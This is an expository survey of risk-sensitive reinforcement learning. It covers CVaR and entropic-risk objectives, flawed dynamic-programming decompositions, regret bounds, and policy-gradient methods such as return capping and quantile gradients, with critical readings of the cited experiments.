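CVaR is the worst-case expected value over distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/τ. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to many steps. Suppose an adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the factors by which he multiplies them have a product of at most 1/τ along any path. The lowest expected total he can force then equals the static CVaR. A policy that maximises CVaR is therefore also robust to model errors within this limit.

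In the coin example, the adversary has a budget of 2. If the learner plans to gamble, the adversary can use the whole budget either to make the coin always land tails, leaving the gamble fair, or to make the gamble always fail, leaving the coin unchanged. Either way, the expected reward is 0.5. Under the recursive objective, the adversary gets a new budget of 2 at each step, so it can do both, and the expected reward falls to 0. Chow and colleagues regard this objective as very conservative, because the worst can happen at every step.

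The extra part of the state could also be the adversary's remaining budget instead of the remaining target. If he multiplies the probability of the next state by some factor, the level τ for the rest of the problem is multiplied by the same factor. For example, after he doubles the chance of tails, the new level is 1, and the learner should judge the gamble by its mean. This decomposition, due to Pflug and Pichler, gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues extended it by letting the learner pick the best action for each state and level. Their method seemed attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1, and because one calculation was supposed to give optimal policies for every initial τ. Many later algorithms built on it.

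Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) show in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the decomposition can fail, however finely one divides the range of levels. In their counterexample, τ is 0.5 and a fair coin leads to one of two states. In the first, the learner can take 0 or accept a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. In the second, she receives 10. If she takes 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so her CVaR is 0. If she gambles, her CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

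The error comes from the order of moves. In CVaR, the learner fixes her policy and the adversary then responds. If her policy is to take 0, he makes the first state certain, and she gets 0. In the decomposition, she can respond to him. If he makes the first state certain, the level there becomes 1, and she switches to the gamble, whose mean is 40. He therefore does best to give the first state a probability of 0.6. The level there is then also 0.6, both of her actions are worth 0, and the overall value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. But the adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR, so the learner has no actual move to respond to. An algorithm that breaks the tie between her two actions in favour of the gamble would return a value of 4 for a policy whose CVaR is −14.

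A similar decomposition for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed, though Hau and colleagues give a corrected version for that case. Their decomposition for VaR does find optimal policies, because it takes a maximum over levels instead of a minimum, and the maxima over levels and policies can be taken in either order. Methods that track accumulated reward, like that of Bäuerle and Ott, are unaffected.

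In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) ask whether a better algorithm could fix the approach. They prove that the decomposition never assigns a policy a value below its true CVaR. They also construct a process in which no single policy based on the state and the current level is optimal for every initial level τ, because different initial levels require incompatible actions. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion that matters.

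### Is inconsistency a defect?

One argument against static CVaR is that someone could exploit its reversals. At the start of the coin example, a learner who expects to change her mind would pay up to 0.1 for a contract that forces her to gamble after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, she would pay up to 0.4 to get out of it. If she pays 0.05 for the contract and 0.3 for her release, she ends up with 0.95 after heads and 0.05 after tails, compared with 1 and 0.4 if she had made neither deal. This works only if she doesn't foresee the second deal, because the contract would be worth nothing to her if she knew she could buy her way out.

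An inconsistent risk measure can also lead a supervisor to reject a position today that will certainly be acceptable tomorrow. Suppose a bank holds the position that Artzner and colleagues describe and owes 1. Its CVaR tomorrow will be zero after either event, so the supervisor will accept it then, but its CVaR today is −0.375, so the supervisor rejects it now. A time-consistent measure rules out this conflict. Consistency also matters in practice when a bank has to find new capital partway through, because its risk at that point then has consequences of its own.

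The case for commitment starts with a difference in what the two evaluations measure. Suppose 1,000 patients face the coin example, where a first treatment cures half of them and the rest need a second one. If every patient in the second group takes the gamble, the 500 patients with the worst outcomes average about 0.5, compared with 0.4 if they take the sure treatment. A hospital that cares about its worst-off half should therefore choose the gamble, but a patient in the second group who looks at the worst half of her own possible outcomes should refuse it. Neither is mistaken, and they would still disagree if they decided at the same moment.

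Kupper and Schachermayer note that preferences like these lead to inconsistency, at least when people do not update them in a suitable way. One suitable way is to carry the remaining target forward, which is easy for a program that follows a fixed policy. In the coin example, this raises the learner's CVaR from 0.4 to 0.5. The drawback is that two learners in the same state, with the same prospects, may act differently because of the rewards they have already received.

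Commitment seems better when only the total matters and nobody will revise the policy midway. But if a patient must consent again before the second treatment and judges the gamble by her own CVaR at that point, a plan that relies on her accepting it will predictably fail, so the hospital can't count on the plan's value of 0.5.

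## How much regret must a learner suffer over many steps?

Dynamic programming requires known transition probabilities. A learner without them must estimate them from its own episodes, and its regret depends on how often it reaches the states that matter for its risk measure. S now denotes the number of states (not the arm that always gives a reward of 0.6), A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes.

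Papers on this problem use two reward scales. In some, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total over an episode can be as high as H. In others, the total is between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward by H divides the regret by H, but under log-exponential risk the preferences stay the same only if β is multiplied by H.

### Static CVaR

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound for static CVaR, the CVaR of an episode's total reward. Their algorithm plans in an optimistic copy of the MDP, with an extra state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. It moves a little probability from each observed transition to the extra state, and moves more when it has less data, so poorly explored actions look attractive. The regret is at most of order √(S³AH³K)/τ when rewards are at most 1 per step, and √(S³AHK)/τ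 when the total reward of an episode is at most 1.

Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(SAK/τ) on the second scale, by turning the problem into a large bandit. Their MDP is a tree in which every action leads to a different branch and only the last step pays anything. Each path through the tree works like an arm, and there are about S(A − 1) paths, so the bandit lower bound applies with that many arms. (As in the bandit theorem, the stated condition on K is too weak. The proof needs K to be at least about SA/τ.)

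The upper bound of Bastani and colleagues exceeds this lower bound by a factor of S√(H/τ). For S = 10 states, H = 10 steps and τ = 0.05, the factor is about 141.

### How CVaR-UCBVI works

Wang and colleagues closed most of the gap with an algorithm called CVaR-UCBVI. It plans with the remaining target, which is an initial target b minus the rewards collected so far. In each episode, it does the following:

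1. Estimate every transition probability by its observed frequency.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For each state, remaining target and action, average the expected shortfall over the estimated next states and subtract a bonus for uncertainty.
3. In each state and for each remaining target, select the action with the lowest result, and replace a negative result with zero.
4. Choose the initial target b that maximises b − W(b)/τ, where W(b) is the resulting low estimate of the expected shortfall from the initial state.
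5. Play the selected actions, subtracting each reward from the target.

Subtracting the bonus lowers the estimated shortfall and so raises the estimated CVaR, which makes the algorithm optimistic. The algorithm assumes that the learner knows the reward distributions, and therefore how the remaining target will change, so the learner only has to explore the transitions. Data collected with one target are equally useful for all the others.

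The simplest bonus is √(log(HSAK/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the learner has taken the action in that state and δ is the acceptable failure probability. It gives a regret of order √(SAHK)/τ. A second bonus, based on Bernstein's inequality, uses the estimated variance of the shortfall. The variances of the H steps in an episode add up to no more than the variance of the final shortfall, which is at most 1. This removes the factor √H from the regret, leaving √(SAK)/τ.

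That is still a factor of 1/√τ above the lower bound. Removing this factor requires the variance of the final shortfall to be about τ instead of 1. The variance is at most τ when the shortfall is measured from the true τ-quantile, as in the bandit proof, but the algorithm chooses its target from estimates. Wang and colleagues could show that the chosen target is close to the quantile only by assuming that every policy's total reward has a probability density above some positive minimum. An MDP with a finite list of possible rewards never meets this assumption, and they left open whether it was necessary.

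### Removing the continuity assumption

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that a continuity assumption is not needed for this regret bound. The algorithm stays the same, and the proof adds one short step.

Consider a target of 0. Rewards are never negative, so the total can't fall short of 0, and b − W(b)/τ is zero at b = 0. The algorithm picks the best target, so at the chosen b this expression is at least zero. Therefore

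W(b) ≤ τb ≤ τ.

W(b) underestimates the true expected shortfall by some estimation error w, so the true expected shortfall is at most τ + w. Since the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than the shortfall. Its variance is therefore at most its mean, which is at most τ + w. The errors w shrink as data accumulate and affect only the lower-order terms of the regret.

This argument does not require locating the quantile. For arm R at τ = 0.1, every target from 0 to 1 is equally good, so no amount of data could single one out. The variance of the shortfall is at most 0.09 whichever target the algorithm picks.

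With L = log(HSAK/δ), Chen's bound is

regret ≤ 25L√(SAK/τ) + 300SAHK^(1/4)L²/τ + 400S²AHL³/τ.

The leading term in Chen's theorem matches the lower bound apart from constants and logarithms, which settles the long-run rate. The other two terms still grow as 1/τ and can exceed it for many episodes. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and τ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term becomes the largest only after about 1.6 billion episodes. With those factors included and δ = 0.01, the whole bound exceeds K for the first 3.4 trillion episodes, so it is uninformative until then.

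No program can repeat the backward calculation for every target between 0 and 1, so Wang and colleagues round rewards up to multiples of a small number η. The rounding adds at most KHη/τ to the regret. With η = 1/√K, which they suggest to make this a lower-order term, the bound on the added regret is H√K/τ, which grows as fast in K as the leading term and faster as τ shrinks. In the example, it is ten times √(SAK/τ). Reducing it to that size requires an η ten times smaller, which makes the calculation about a hundred times longer.

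### Log-exponential risk

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for log-exponential risk in MDPs, with rewards of up to 1 per step. One of their algorithms, RSVI, also works backwards. For each state and action, it averages exp(−β × (reward + value of the next state)) over past visits and subtracts a bonus. A smaller exponential means a higher value, so this is again optimism. It then takes the logarithm to get a value and moves back one step. The regret is at most of order

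((e^(3βH²) − 1)/(βH²)) × H²S√(AK).

For β = 1 and H = 10, the first factor is about 10¹²⁸. A learner can't lose more than H per episode, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has completed more than 10²⁶⁰ episodes.

Fei and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order ((e^(βH/2) − 1)/β) × √K, so some exponential growth in βH is unavoidable. They point out that the risk-adjusted value lies between 0 and H for every β, so its scale doesn't explain this growth.

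The H² in the exponent of the upper bound comes from taking a logarithm at every step. An average exponential can be as small as e^(−βH), and taking the logarithm of such a small number magnifies estimation errors by up to e^(βH). These factors multiply over H steps. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Fei and three colleagues, avoids this by passing the exponentials from step to step and taking the logarithm only at the end, so errors are only averaged along the way. The bound becomes ((e^(βH) − 1)/β) × HS√(AK), and the exponential in the example falls to about 22,000.

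The upper bound still had e^(βH), while the lower bound had e^(βH/2). Hu and Leung (2023) reduced the dependence on the number of states but not the exponent. Liang and Luo (2022) proved a lower bound for risk-seeking learners that grows with S, A and H as √(SAHK), but has only e^(βH/6). Xu and colleagues obtained a similar bound with e^(βH/3) for risk-averse learners.

Essakine and Vernade closed the gap in 2026. Their upper and lower bounds both have a leading term of order

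((e^(βG/2) − e^(−βG/2))/β) × √(SAHK),

where G is the largest total reward that an episode can pay. G is at most H, but it may be much smaller if most steps pay nothing. For β = 1 and G = 10, the exponential part is about 148. The upper bound has a second term of order e^(βH)S²AH/β, which grows only logarithmically with K and has no counterpart in the lower bound. For S = 10, A = 2 and G = H = 10, the leading term overtakes it after roughly 440 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

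### Where the exponential factor comes from

In Essakine and Vernade's hardest problems, the learner chooses when to leave a waiting state, which path to take through a tree and which action to take at the end. It then enters either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or a bad state, which gives no reward. The learner has to find the one combination of time, path and action, out of about SAH, that is slightly less likely to lead to the bad state.

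As in the bandit problem, the hardest case is the one where successes and failures contribute about equally to the average exponential. The probability of failure, p, is then about e^(−βG), and the average is about 2p. Raising the risk-adjusted value by a small amount ε requires a reduction in p of about 2βεp. To detect that reduction, the learner needs about

p/(2βεp)² = e^(βG)/(4β²ε²)

visits to each combination. Finding a policy within ε of the best, a task known as best-policy identification, should therefore take about e^(βG)SAH/(β²ε²) episodes. Essakine and Vernade prove that, for small ε, this rate is both necessary and sufficient, apart from logarithms. If we solve for the smallest ε that K episodes can detect and multiply it by K, we get the regret rate above.

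Converting the earlier regret bounds into a number of episodes would give e^(2βH). Those bounds combine the largest possible error in the exponentials with the smallest possible average. The two can't occur together, because the exponentials vary a lot only if some episodes go badly, and bad episodes also raise the average. Essakine and Vernade instead use the variance divided by the square of the average, which is at most of order e^(βG).

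This ratio also measures how far the pessimistic distribution Q* in the dual formula is from the nominal one. For arm R at β = 3, the ratio is 3.9. The learner has to evaluate outcomes under Q*, where failures are common, using data in which failures are rare.

### Simulators and fixed data

A simulator that can sample any action in any state would spare the learner the trouble of reaching remote states, but it doesn't remove the exponential factor. Bahrami and colleagues study this case for endless processes with a discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. They apply log-exponential risk recursively with the same β at every step. To estimate the value of every action to within ε, their method needs at most about

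SA e^(β/(1−γ))/((1 − γ)²β²ε²)

samples. An earlier lower bound by Mortensen and Talebi is the same except for the factor (1 − γ)², while their upper bound had twice the exponent. For γ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, the improvement is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee for finding a near-optimal policy is weaker by a further factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller.

A learner may also have to rely on a fixed set of past data. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, prove that in the worst case it needs at least about

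SC(e^(x/2) − e^(−x/2))²/((1 − γ)β²ε²)

samples, where x = β/(1 − γ) and C is large if the data rarely include the actions that the best policy takes. The exponential part is the square of the one in Essakine and Vernade's regret bound, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of G. Because the learner can't explore, the algorithm is pessimistic instead of optimistic, and lowers its estimates wherever data are scarce. Its upper bound has the same exponential part but also grows when the best policy rarely visits some state.

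### Recursive CVaR

Static and recursive log-exponential risk coincide without discounting, so the bounds for episodes cover both. Applying CVaR afresh at every step makes learning much harder. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this objective for tasks such as flying an unmanned helicopter, where a failure at any moment could be fatal. Let w be the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

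min(1/√w, 1/√(τ^(H−1))) × HS√(HAK)/τ.

The first factor reflects a mismatch between the states the learner visits and those that determine its score. At each step, recursive CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad next state by up to 1/τ. After H − 1 steps, a state can therefore have up to 1/τ^(H−1) times as much weight in the objective as in the data.

One of Du and colleagues' hard problems is a chain of states. Suppose τ = 0.05, the chain has five states, and the learner moves from each state to the next with probability 0.1. Otherwise it usually enters a state that gives high rewards for the rest of the episode. At the end of the chain, one action is slightly less likely than the others to lead to a low-reward state. The learner reaches the end about once in 10,000 episodes. But at every step, continuing along the chain is the worst outcome and has a probability above τ, so recursive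 CVaR treats reaching the end as certain. A wrong choice there therefore adds to the regret in every episode, even if the learner never reaches the end. Static CVaR could raise the probability of reaching the end from 0.0001 to at most 0.002.

Du and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H√(AK/(τw)) for problems of this kind. They also give an example where the bound is √(AK/τ^(H−1)), so in the worst case regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

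As τ approaches 0, these bounds become infinite, but regret in the limiting problem stops growing. The objective is then the lowest total reward that could occur, which depends on which transitions are possible and not on how likely they are. Du and colleagues' algorithm for this case treats the next states observed so far as the only possible ones. It can therefore overestimate an action but never underestimate it, so it keeps choosing an overrated action until the bad outcome occurs. Once the relevant outcomes have occurred, it makes no more mistakes. The total regret doesn't depend on K, but it can be very large because it is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest transition.

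### Optimized certainty equivalents

Xu and colleagues extend the analysis to a family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents. For a concave, nondecreasing utility function u with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero, the measure is

max over b of b + E[u(X − b)].

One can think of b as the part of an uncertain income X that someone spends today, leaving X − b for later. If u(t) is t/τ for losses and 0 for gains, the formula becomes Rockafellar and Uryasev's for CVaR. If u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, it gives log-exponential risk. If u is a quadratic that becomes flat after its peak, it gives a version of mean-variance.

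Their algorithm applies the chosen measure recursively and adds a bonus proportional to the size of u at the largest possible loss. The upper bound on its regret also depends on the slope of u at large losses, because that slope limits how much the measure can multiply the probability of a bad next state. For CVaR, the slope is 1/τ at every step. When τ is small, the bound is of order S√(AK/τ^(H+1)), which is smaller than Du and colleagues' worst-case bound by a factor of H².

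For log-exponential risk, the slope at a loss of x is e^(βx). Multiplying the slopes over all the steps gives a factor of e^(βH²/4), which puts H² back into the exponent. The general method can't use the exponential Bellman equation, which is specific to exponential utility. Despite its weaker guarantee, Xu and colleagues' algorithm could outperform those from the 2021 paper in their simulations on randomly generated MDPs.

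### The bounds on one scale

The table gives the leading terms without constants or logarithms. The total reward in an episode is assumed to be between 0 and 1, and β is measured per unit of that total.

| Objective | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | √(S³AHK)/τ (Bastani and colleagues) | √(SAK/τ) (Wang and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions both unknown |
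| Static CVaR | √(SAK/τ) (Chen) | √(SAK/τ) (Wang and colleagues) | Known reward distributions; same transitions at every step |
| Log-exponential | ((e^(β/2) − e^(−β/2))/β)√(SAHK) (Essakine and Vernade) | The same | Fixed reward for each action in each state; transitions may differ between steps |
| Recursive CVaR, small τ | S√(AK/τ^(H+1))/H (Xu and colleagues) | √(AK/τ^(H−1))/H (Du and colleagues) | Known, fixed rewards; no step pays more than 1/H |
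| Recursive worst case | Does not grow with K (Du and colleagues) | Does not grow with K | Fixed rewards; depends on the rarest transitions |

Comparing the published formulas without converting them to the same units can be misleading. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and τ = 0.05, the bound of Bastani and colleagues is about 28,000√K as printed, and Wang and colleagues' simplest bound is about 280√K. A factor of ten in this hundredfold difference comes from the units. On the common scale, the successive upper bounds for static CVaR are about 2,800√K, 280√K, 89√K and 20√K.

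For the same numbers, the lower bound for recursive CVaR is about 100,000√K. A learner's regret on this scale is at most 1 per episode, so the bound can hold only after more than ten billion episodes.

The choice of scale matters even more for log-exponential risk. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, β is 1, and the number of steps doubles from 10 to 20. The leading term of Essakine and Vernade's bound grows by a factor of 210. The corresponding term for static CVaR grows by a factor of 2.8 if transitions may differ between steps, which amounts to having SH states instead of S. But if the total reward over an episode is at most 1 and β stays fixed, both terms grow only by a factor of √2.

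The exponential factor thus depends on β times the range G of the total reward, and the number of steps affects it only by widening that range. A learner who wants the hardest failures to have a probability of about 5% needs βG to be about 3. The exponential factor then makes the leading term only about 40% larger than it is for a risk-neutral learner. If the learner keeps that β while episodes become ten times as long and their total reward ten times as large, βG rises to 30, and the hardest failures have a probability of about one in ten trillion.

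## What goes wrong when these measures are optimised from sampled returns?

The algorithms behind the regret bounds keep separate estimates for every state and action, which is impossible when a state is a camera image or a set of joint angles. In these problems the policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters determine the probability of each action. In the policy gradient method, the learner plays a batch of episodes, adjusts the parameters to make good episodes more likely, and repeats.

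Let R be an episode's return (its total reward), and let g be the direction to move the parameters to make that episode's actions more likely. For any function f, the gradient of E[f(R)] is E[f(R) × g]. The average of g is zero, because making some episodes more likely makes others less likely. Subtracting a constant from f(R) therefore doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, and a well-chosen constant makes it less noisy.

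### The CVaR gradient ignores most episodes

At the best target b in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a tiny change in b makes no difference, so the gradient of CVaR is simply the gradient of −E[(b − R)⁺]/τ. With N episodes and a sample τ-quantile q, the standard estimate is

−((q − R₁)⁺g₁ + … + (q − R_N)⁺g_N) / (τN).

Suppose τ = 0.2 and ten episodes return 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12, so the quantile is 3. The worst episode gets a weight of −1, which makes its actions less likely. The episode at the quantile gets zero because it has no shortfall. The eight above it also get zero, so the update would be the same if the best episode had returned 1,200 instead of 12.

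In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction τ of episodes would cut the variance of this gradient to at most τ times its usual value. They approximate this by oversampling harsh conditions, such as busy hours for a self-driving car, which requires some control over the training environment.

### When all the bad episodes score alike

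Now suppose the ten returns are 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The quantile is 0 and no episode falls below it, so the whole gradient is zero and the learner learns nothing from the six episodes that did better. Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success".

More data would not help, because the objective itself is flat. If a policy fails 40% of the time, its worst fifth of outcomes consists entirely of failures, and this is still true when the failure rate drops to 35%. The gradient estimate is nonzero only when, through sampling error, failures make up less than a fifth of the batch. At a 40% failure rate, the chance of this is 4.6% for a batch of ten and about 1 in 170,000 for a batch of a hundred.

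Greenberg and colleagues encountered the problem in a maze where the short route to the target passes a guard post. A guard is there 20% of the time and, when present, deducts an average of 32 points. Reaching the target earns 16 points. The short route has the higher mean return, but the long route has the higher CVaR at τ = 0.05. During training with the standard gradient, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of these had the same low return. To address this, they started with τ = 1 and lowered it gradually. This can also fail, because a learner that has settled on the short route may never switch to the long one.

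### Return capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but caps its return at C, then maximises the mean of min(R, C). Since min(R, C) equals C − (C − R)⁺, this is equivalent to minimising the expected shortfall from a fixed target, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. If C is the τ-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy, the policy that maximises the capped mean also maximises CVaR.

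With a cap of 5, the second batch becomes four 0s and six 5s. Subtracting the mean of 3 gives each failure a weight of −3 and each success a weight of 2, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

The best policy's quantile is unknown, so Mead and colleagues move the cap towards the current policy's quantile after each batch, but never let it fall below a chosen minimum. The minimum matters because if the cap equalled the current quantile, the expected gradient would be the ordinary CVaR gradient times τ and would vanish in the same places. Capped episodes can still help train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and makes the updates less noisy.

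The experiments compare return capping with the plain CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, which applies the PPO algorithm to only the worst episodes. In a version of the guarded maze at τ = 0.05, all six runs of return capping found the long route. Of six CVaR-PPO runs, two found it, one took the short route and three never learned to reach the target. No run of the plain gradient reached the target. On a driving task, return capping and CVaR-PPO had similar average results, but only after Mead and colleagues left out two failed CVaR-PPO runs out of eight.

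In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value worked worst. With a high cap, short routes score better from the start, and the learner settles on the guarded one. With a lower cap, routes of different lengths score the same at first, so the learner keeps exploring.

### Mixture policies and quantile gradients

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy, which can learn from all the data, with an adjustable one that adds caution. It suits problems that need caution in only some states. Mead and colleagues tested it on a simulated lunar lander that earns a random bonus for landing on the right, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. At τ = 0.2 the CVaR of that bonus alone is −70, so a risk-averse policy should land on the left. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral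 policy, probably because its two parts favoured opposite behaviour. Return capping learned to land on the left, but it needed a minimum cap based on the risk-neutral policy, which took an extra 400,000 steps to learn.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below τ. Unlike CVaR, a quantile has a valid decomposition over states and levels, so the learner can improve it from individual steps of any episode. The method works as follows:

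1. Train a network to predict the quantiles of future reward in each state.
2. For each episode, draw a level at random between 0 and τ and look up the corresponding quantile of the return, which serves as a target.
3. After each step, subtract the reward from the target and find the level at which the next state's predicted quantile reaches what remains.
4. Make an action more likely if it beats the predicted quantile more often than expected.
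5. Average this gradient with the ordinary CVaR gradient.

Both parts have the same objective, so averaging them does not change it. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part converges on its own, but its weight can shrink to zero during training.

Each method ran ten times on three tasks, updating the policy after every 20 episodes. In a maze at τ = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient learned nothing useful, return capping found the safe route in some runs, and the new method found it quickly and reliably. On the lunar lander, only the new method landed on the left nearly every time. In a pendulum task with a noisy region, return capping earned high rewards but often entered that region, while the new method mostly avoided it.

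The maze comparison may understate how well return capping performs, because Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap, which had worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes.

### Exponential utility

For log-exponential risk, the gradient is −(1/β) times a weighted average of the directions g, in which episode i has the weight

exp(−βRᵢ) / (exp(−βR₁) + … + exp(−βR_N)).

Every episode counts, but not equally. The table shows the shares for the first batch of ten returns:

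| Return | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 12 (four episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-exponential, β = 0.1 | 16% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| Log-exponential, β = 1 | 82% | 11% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of nine episodes at β = 0.1, and of 1.4 episodes at β = 1.

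The second batch, with its four zeros, is not a problem for the log-exponential objective. At β = 1 each failure has a weight of about 0.25 and each success almost none. Subtracting the average weight of 0.1 shows that the update makes failures less likely and successes more likely. A lower failure rate always raises the log-exponential value, so there is no plateau.

Small batches bias the estimate because they often miss the worst outcomes. Arm R, which fails a tenth of the time, has a value of about 0.23 at β = 10, but a batch of ten pulls has a 35% chance of containing no failure, and the estimate is then 1.

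The exponentials can also be too large or too small for a computer to store. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−βR) rounds to zero once βR passes about 104, so at β = 1 a network trained on these values could not tell a return of 150 from one of 500. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, demonstrate the problem on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. They tested risk-averse and risk-seeking learners, each with β at 0.1 and 1. The risk-averse learners' value estimates and gradients shrank almost to zero, and the risk-seeking learners' exploded. Only one of the four learned to balance the pole.

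The fix is to have the network predict the logarithm x of the exponential value instead of the value itself. If y is the logarithm of the target, the update contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). Factoring out the larger of the two exponentials in the difference leaves a number between −1 and 1, multiplied by a single factor that may be huge or tiny. The algorithm rescales that factor and clips the result. With this change, all four learners succeeded. However, CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so the experiment tests numerical stability and gives little evidence about whether the learners act cautiously.

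### Tail-sensitive learning in November 2026

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential utility recursively, with the same β at every step. Its critic uses the dual formula to avoid the logarithm of an average exponential. Finding the worst-case distribution Q is hard, so the algorithm fits Q to the observed transitions instead.

With this shortcut, the pessimism disappears once Q matches the true distribution. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the critic then does ordinary risk-neutral learning with an altered reward. If positive β means risk aversion, this reward is r + γH/β, where γ is the discount factor and H is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A learner meant to be cautious therefore receives a bonus for unpredictability. At β = 0.01, a state that leads to one of two others with equal probability receives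 a bonus of about 69γ. This makes it hard to tell how much of the measured behaviour comes from exponential utility.

The experiments used five runs per setting. In CliffWalking, a grid where the shortest path runs along a cliff, the risk-averse learner stayed furthest from the edge and took 17 steps on average, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral learner and 15 for the risk-seeking one. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the risk-averse learner kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable, while a risk-neutral baseline drove it to a fatal low. Both received only the current glucose level as input, with no information about meals.

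The last test was a portfolio of ten large American stocks and a proxy for the rest of the market. The learners trained on data from 2013 to 2019 and traded from 2021 to 2023:

| Learner | Cumulative return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, β = 0.1 | +46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| Risk-averse, β = 0.05 | +24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
| Risk-averse, β = 0.01 | +22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
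| Risk-neutral | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| CVaR baseline | +47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

The drawdowns are uncompounded, so they can exceed 100%. Jonnalagadda and colleagues chose β = 0.01 because it did best in 2020, the validation year. The CVaR baseline, which learns the whole distribution of returns, beat that setting on all three metrics. They argue that their method's advantage is control, since β moves the policy smoothly between safety and return. The table doesn't support this, because the most cautious learner earned the most and the middle one had the smallest drawdown. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A portfolio that gains 46% has a positive average return, so its Sharpe ratio can't be −0.86 with a risk-free rate of zero, unless the two figures are averages over runs with very different results.

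### Setting τ and β

τ is a share of cases, so a hospital can decide to look after its worst-off 5% without knowing how the software scores outcomes. The experiments described here mostly use values between 0.05 and 0.2. The batch size sets a practical lower limit, since at τ = 0.05 a batch of 20 episodes has a single episode in its tail.

β is measured per unit of reward, so it must change whenever someone rescales the rewards. Jonnalagadda and colleagues propose setting it from the mean μ and variance σ² of a risk-neutral policy's returns:

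β = c|μ|/σ²,

where c is between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse learner. The variance penalty βσ²/2 is then c/2 times the mean, so at c = 1 the learner gives up about half the mean to account for variance. For arm R, c = 0.3 gives β = 3. Doubling all rewards halves β, as it should.

The rule depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward does not change the choice between arms, but it raises β for arm R from 3 to about 36. If the mean is zero, β is also zero, whatever the risk.

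Another approach is to start from a specific bad event. If an outcome with probability p is worse than the usual one by an amount D, it gets half the total exponential weight when

β = log((1 − p)/p)/D.

For a 1% chance of losing $1,000 to count as much as everything else, β should be about 0.0046 per dollar. The formula gives 2.2 for arm R.

### Risk levels that change over time

An investor may become more cautious in a downturn, and a robot may do the same on rough ground. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) studies a learner whose risk level τ follows a given schedule while its costs also drift. Regret compares the learner's decision in each round with the best decision for that round. Let V be the total drift in costs plus the sum of all changes in τ. Over T rounds, with enough samples per round, the regret is at most of order T^(2/3)V^(1/3)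 if the learner observes the gradients of its costs, and T^(4/5)V^(1/5) if it observes only the costs.

Lowering τ steadily from 1 to 0.05, as in Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, adds only 0.95 to V however many steps it takes, whereas moving τ back and forth adds to V with every move. The constants in the bound grow as one over the square of the smallest τ, so changes can increase the bound much more when τ is small.

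In a simulation of parking prices, the target occupancy rose from 65% to 70% after 200 of 500 rounds, and the risk level rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Both algorithms approached the best price, and the one with gradients did so faster. The simulation is less informative about caution, because the paper treats the risk level inconsistently. Wang and colleagues say that the operator becomes more conservative, but they describe the risk level as the share of worst outcomes to average. By that definition, 0.8 is less cautious than 0.5. One of their formulas for CVaR fits this description, but another treats a higher level as more cautious.

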